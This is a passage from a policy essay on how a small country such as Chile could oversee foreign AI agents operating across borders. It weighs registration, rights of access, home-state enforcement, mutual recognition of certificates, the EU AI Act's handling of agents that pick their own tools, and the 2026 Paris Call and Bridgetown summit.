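A rule that tells shops to keep out unregistered agents would also give them a respectable reason to keep out competitors. Amazon sold $68 billion of advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product is no use to advertisers. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, and in 2025 it was testing a "Buy For Me" feature that buys goods from other companies' websites. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools.

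Amazon replies that companies that buy from other businesses on customers' behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Its complaint about agents that hide and handle passwords is fair. But in 2025 its robots.txt file also restricted agents that Amazon could identify by name. An agent can therefore identify itself and still be unwelcome, which gives its developer a reason to hide it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents in time, if the "value exchange" is right.

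*The Agentic Web* proposes to change that incentive by law. Anyone entitled to use a service would ordinarily be entitled to use it through an authorised agent. The agent would have to disclose its purpose and whom it acts for, and the site would have to disclose how it treats agents. The site could restrict an agent only to prevent a concrete harm, and would have to use the least restrictive means. For example, a shop worried about stolen passwords could make customers confirm each payment, but it could not ban agents altogether.

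A right of access would give foreign operators a reason to register, because registered agents could get into sites that now refuse them. It would also make sites bear some of the cost of agents' mistakes. In a Visa study that CNBC reported, 22 models failed about 43% of their shopping tasks, and in more than half of the failures the agent bought something that did not meet the customer's requirements. Some shops' terms already say they are not liable for such purchases. A law that forced shops to admit agents would have to specify whether the shop, the customer or the operator pays. Making a foreign operator liable would have little effect unless someone in Chile could be made to pay on its behalf, so the right of access would work best if the operator had a registered local representative. If Chile gave the right to local agents but not to Singaporean ones that met the same conditions,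 it could face a trade complaint like Antigua's.

### Which foreign agents this would stop

Blocking and registration work best on agents that need an account and connect openly. The shopping agent needs the woman's airline account, and it connects from a server that the airline can recognise. An agent that trades shares or manages a company's bank account is in a similar position. Users of these agents would not want to lose their accounts, so they have a reason to choose an agent that local sites accept. Chile could probably have reached many of the agents' operators in other ways, because they have paying customers and a reputation to protect.

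Local websites and identity checks can do little about agents that pass as people, whether the woman in Santiago uses a foreign company's browser or the man in Valparaíso runs an open-weight agent himself. Chile could make using an unregistered agent an offence, but it would then be policing its own residents. Other agents don't need an account. An agent can read public pages from any address the site has not blocked, or break into a hospital's systems through a software flaw without reaching the login page. A register would not have helped Hugging Face, which had to notice the intrusion itself.

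Identity checks can still limit how many accounts agents use when a site can't recognise the software. A foreign gang that wants a thousand copies of an agent to post false reviews of Chilean shops needs a thousand accounts. If the review site accepts one account per verified resident, the gang has to buy or steal a thousand Chilean identities.

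## What would cross-border oversight built on these controls look like?

Chile could use all the controls described so far on its own, by giving orders to firms in its territory. But Peru, Brazil and the European Union can do the same, so the shopping agent's operator may face several sets of demands about the same booking. Governments could reduce the overlap by relying on a large market's rules, asking the operator's home state to act, or accepting each other's checks. The table compares these three arrangements with the present one, in which each country sets its own terms.

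| Arrangement | Who pays most | What Chile gains | If two states' rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state sets terms for access | Operators, once per country | Immediate control over its own market | The operator obeys one, splits its service or leaves |
| Others inherit a large market's terms | Operators, once | Free protection, but no say in it | The larger market usually wins |
| Home state enforces for others | The home state's regulators and police | Action against the operator itself | The home state's law usually wins |
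| States recognise each other's checks | Operators once, and governments that supervise the checkers | Tests it could not afford alone | Recognition stops where the rules differ |

### Separate terms for each market

Italy, South Korea, Brazil and Indonesia each restricted a foreign company's service until the company made concessions. None of them needed a treaty, and each could target the harm its own residents had suffered.

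Chile would have less bargaining power than Brazil had over X, because it has about a tenth of Brazil's population and an operator would lose much less by leaving.

Suppose Chile requires operators to keep a full log of every booking for a year, so that a judge can see what an agent did, and Peru requires them to delete guests' passport details after 30 days. The woman's trip to Cusco falls under both rules. If the laws allow it, the operator can keep the log and delete only the passport details from it. Otherwise it has to break one of the laws or stop booking trips between the two countries. Trade law offers little help, because it mostly concerns whether a state treats foreign companies unfairly, and both rules could apply equally to local ones. The operator will probably obey whichever state can cost it more money.

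### Terms inherited from a large market

A company that sells in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to run several versions of its service. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because EU rules often spread this way. Countries that had no part in writing the rules then get some of the benefit.

AI services are easy to divide by country, which weakens the effect. After Italy's order, OpenAI gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, and X promised to block sexualised Grok images only where they were illegal. Chile is more likely to get features that an operator builds once for all its customers. European standards bodies are now writing technical standards for the AI Act. In *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, Donnelly suggests that these could define proper oversight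 of highly autonomous systems through limits on what an agent may do, checkpoints and audit trails. An operator that adds a log and a stop button for European customers has little reason to remove them for Chileans.

But Chile could not enforce the controls it had inherited. If the operator stopped keeping the log for Chilean users, it would break no Chilean law, and European regulators would have no reason to pursue it. Chile would also inherit European priorities. The AI Act probably doesn't class the shopping agent as high-risk, however many complaints Chile's consumer agency receives about it.

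Regulators of a large market also need a credible threat to refuse entry. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that governing a technology is very different from controlling the capabilities that make it powerful. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that even a brief lead in fields such as cybersecurity may be an enormous advantage, so Europe would lose a lot without the best American models. The essay recommends that Europe make the dependence mutual while reducing its own. Until then, a company with a leading American model knows that excluding the model would hurt Europe as well as the company.

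When two large markets disagree, smaller countries can come under pressure from both. American chip rules already push Malaysian data centres to turn away Chinese customers whom Malaysian law allows them to serve. An operator that depends on an American model and sells mainly to Europeans could face similar pressure from the United States and Europe.

### Enforcement by the home state

Unlike Chile, Singapore can search the operator's office, question its staff, freeze its bank account and order it to change or stop the agent. Under this arrangement, Chile would send evidence to Singapore, which would act on it.

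Singapore would pay for the investigation, and Chileans would get most of the benefit. Singapore might agree to protect its reputation as a business hub, or because it expects similar help in return. Chile can't offer much, since few companies run agents from Chile that could harm Singaporeans. A treaty would help, because a country that has promised assistance to all members can't easily refuse the small ones.

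*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies the lack of standard procedures as a weakness in cross-border enforcement. It recommends joint investigations and shared evidence collection, modeled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Members must criminalize acts such as hacking and computer fraud. They help each other preserve and obtain electronic evidence, and each keeps a contact point open around the clock.

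This works well against the fraud gang, because almost every country punishes fraud. It works badly for much other regulation, because a home state rarely punishes conduct that its own law allows. The home state's law therefore usually decides any conflict. Singapore might help Chile catch a thief but not enforce a Chilean rule on how agents disclose their fees. Ofcom had the same problem with American websites whose content was largely lawful in the United States. This approach also doesn't help Chile if the home state is behind an attack.

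A home state can also use its power over operators for its own purposes. After the June 2026 American order on two Anthropic models, *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) described a wave of concern about Europe's dependence on American companies. Chavez argues that Washington can't promise never to cut allies off, but could set clear rules for when it would and eventually write those rules into law. Such rules would protect allies from a sudden loss of service but would not oblige the United States to act against an operator at an ally's request.

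### How much cooperation there is

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, measures how far this kind of cooperation has progressed. Its contributors included academics and companies from several countries. The researchers looked for public evidence, up to 31 August 2026, of 130 specific arrangements and actions in 24 countries, and grouped these into 22 indicators. One indicator covers recognition of foreign certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had arrangements in this area that the researchers call relatively stable.

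To reach that level, a country had to meet three conditions. It had to have issued at least one ruling or decision on a foreign AI provider since January 2024. It had to have worked with another country on an AI-related matter, by investigating jointly, assisting with enforcement or just cooperating on information. It also needed either a channel for cross-border complaints or a way of reviewing foreign AI services.

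Several countries in the sample, including Italy and South Korea (over DeepSeek) and Indonesia (over Grok), have acted against foreign AI companies, so cooperation between governments is probably often what's missing. The published figures can't confirm this because the survey has no separate counts for these requirements.

A country could also fall short because its officials do not publish what they do. According to the survey, finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists. The survey also counted only channels that mention AI, so it might have missed an ordinary police request about a fraud that happened to involve an agent. However, the share across all countries is probably lower, because 13 of the 24 countries surveyed were high-income ones, which scored better overall, and the researchers chose countries partly for how much information was available.

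More than half of the 24 had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work, but fewer than 30% had them for exchanging risk information and holding joint exercises with other countries. Governments evidently find it easier to meet than to work together on specific cases. About a third had stable arrangements for agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability.

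### Accepting another state's checks

If Singapore verified the operator and tested its agent, Chile could accept the result without repeating the work. Countries already do this with many product tests, through agreements between their accreditation bodies to trust one another's laboratories. The operator would pay for one set of checks, and Chile would benefit from testers it could not afford to employ.

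*Beyond Training* describes how a group of states could set up a shared certification authority and agree to accept each other's attestations, which are digitally signed statements that, for example, a particular program is running on a particular machine. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the authority that verifies it, so a regulator acting alone has little use for one. The group would coordinate verification, and national authorities and marketplaces would enforce the rules while agents were running.

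Under mutual recognition, every member accepts the others' certificates, so a careless operator will apply to the least demanding member. Members therefore have to inspect each other's testers and suspend recognition when standards slip, which takes staff that a small country may not have. An operator can also change its agent after approval, just as a bus maker can change its buses with an update, so the certificate has to lapse after important changes.

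Governments also need similar rules if they are to recognise each other's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules on the models that most agents use. Australia, India, Japan, Kenya and Singapore have serious-incident reporting instruments that cover AI in general, though some are voluntary. Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom rely on rules for particular sectors. The paper lists no incident-reporting instruments for Canada, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates. A Canadian regulator could accept Singapore's incident reports, but would have few of its own to offer.

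A looser form of cooperation avoids much of this. *Physical AI* (2026), which is mainly about robots and other machines, recommends common incident categories, compatible records, reliable identification of models and safety notices that cross borders. Countries would not have to give up any control or accept each other's approvals. If Singapore found that the shopping agent was storing passwords insecurely, Chile would hear about it and decide for itself whether to act, with the most demanding part of the work already done.

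Chile doesn't always need a partner's agreement either. It could announce that any agent with a valid European or Singaporean certificate may book flights in Chile, and withdraw the offer if the certificates proved unreliable. Chilean operators would get no access abroad in return, but Chile has few of them. If the foreign test didn't cover something Chile wanted, such as a warning in Spanish about fees, it could add just that requirement.

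### Tools the agent picks as it runs

All four arrangements rely on someone knowing which countries are involved, but an agent's task may be under way before anyone knows.

Say the woman asks for a hotel with a view of the strait. The program in Singapore picks a hotel-search service in Germany from an online directory of tools. It uses a translation service in Vietnam to read the reviews. It then gives her name, dates and budget to another company's agent in Estonia, which negotiates the price. Next week the same request might lead to three other countries. Nobody chose these firms in advance, and the firms may not know that an agent called them or that the customer was Chilean.

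Jones named this problem "agentic tool sovereignty" in a 2025 article of that title on the *European Law Blog*. According to Donnelly's summary, Jones considers the AI Act's compliance system "structurally inadequate" for agents that autonomously use other companies' tools in different jurisdictions. Responsibility is spread over many companies, and none of them has a full picture of the agent's decisions or where the data went.

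The Act was designed for a more stable supply chain. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and components, but a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier that its agent hasn't found yet. The Act also requires a new assessment when a system changes substantially in a way that the first assessment did not foresee. If every new tool counted as such a change, the operator would have to repeat the assessment constantly, but if none did, the agent could gain risky new abilities unchecked.

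Donnelly, whose company sells software for complying with AI rules, is less pessimistic than Jones. Like Nannini and colleagues, he thinks the Act covers agents, but he sees its procedures as the weak point. Standards and guidance could fix some of this, but in his view two problems will probably need new legislation. The Act has no suitable category for a tool provider that doesn't know it is part of an agent, and it checks systems only at fixed moments, although agents need continuous checking.

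The simplest way for governments to deal with the question of whose law applies is to hold the operator responsible to the user's country for everything its agent sets in motion. The woman would then have one company to complain about and one law to rely on. Reed and colleagues agree that the user-facing firm should remain primarily responsible in the regulated industries they study, but they want developers and other suppliers to share responsibility according to what each knew and controlled. Sharing responsibility is fairer, but it could leave a Chilean judge pursuing companies in four countries.

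An operator could also limit its agent to an approved list of tools, each with a contract and a known location. The operator's lawyers would favor this, but the agent would be less useful. For example, it could not book a guesthouse in Punta Arenas that had put its booking tool online the day before.

The agent could instead check each new tool before using it. The legal terms that Blycha and colleagues would attach to each registered agent could also name the governing law. If tools carried recognised certificates too, the program in Singapore could refuse any tool from a country outside the scheme before sending the woman's details. The check would take a fraction of a second, but it would work only if tool providers in many countries joined, because an operator that insisted on certificates would otherwise have very few tools to choose from.

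### When every country makes its own rules

One objection to separate national rules is that each can be sensible while all of them together do harm. In an invented example, an operator earns $30,000 a year in each of 50 countries, or $1.5 million in total. Running the service costs $1 million, which leaves a profit of $500,000.

Chile now introduces a registration rule that costs the operator $20,000 a year. The operator will comply, because leaving would cost it $30,000 in sales. Chile gets a safer agent and the operator still makes $480,000. Then the other 49 countries introduce the same rule for the same reason. Compliance now costs $1 million, and the operator loses $500,000 a year. Leaving one country wouldn't help, because each still brings in $10,000 more than its rule costs. The operator closes, and users in all 50 countries lose the service.

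Each government in this scenario acted reasonably, comparing the benefit to its residents with a cost that the operator could easily bear. The market would then be left to mostly American companies large enough to pay all these costs, and the countries that wrote the rules would depend even more on a few foreign firms.

Defenders of national rules reply that most states have no other power. If Chile gave up setting conditions for access, it would rely on other governments to protect Chileans. This worry exists even in Europe, where a Verfassungsblog (2025) article on digital sovereignty argues that, besides building European chips and models, the EU must be able to enforce its law against powerful foreign companies. One country's action can also help others. When South Korea inspected DeepSeek's traffic, it found data transfers that regulators elsewhere could then ask about.

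The reply is a convincing defence of conditions, but it doesn't justify 50 different ones. Suppose the countries in the example agreed on one registration costing $20,000, plus $2,000 for filing it in each country. The operator would pay $120,000 and keep a profit of $380,000, and each country could still refuse an agent that failed. Latin American governments could get part of this benefit by copying each other's forms.

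The objection applies only to honest operators, since a fraud gang would never register and so would pay none of these costs.

### Paris and Bridgetown

Governments made two prominent attempts at a common approach in November 2026. Neither would yet help Chile enforce anything against a foreign operator.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments include France, Japan, Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration is about frontier models, the most capable ones, so it would not require anything of the shopping agent's operator.

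Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating such models, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to share information on serious incidents. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Governments acknowledge that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but do not say how.

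The Call has no deadlines, penalties or enforcement body. Its signatories promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would be useful. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. Enforcement would remain with national authorities, and the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did not sign. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

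Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build these systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

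UN member states have yet to write the requested framework, and the Secretary-General can't impose one on them. The Security Council can pass a binding resolution, but the United States and China could each veto it. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and each would still need its own regulators to apply it to companies.

Even so, the UN proposal offers small countries something that Paris did not. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres wants every country that AI affects to have a say over it, and he noted that some are less able than others to deal with its dangers. Participants in Bridgetown also proposed shared regional pools of the chips used to run AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A Latin American pool could let Chile and its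 neighbours test foreign models together, if the developers gave them access.

China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up, and its aims include beneficial, safe and fair AI, the World Internet Conference reports.

The most practical promise for Chile may be to share incident information, which both Guterres and the Paris signatories want. If Japan found that a foreign agent was stealing card numbers, a prompt warning could let Chilean banks block it before it reached their customers. Chile did not sign the Paris Call, so for now it would depend on Japan's goodwill or on an older channel between police forces or cybersecurity agencies.
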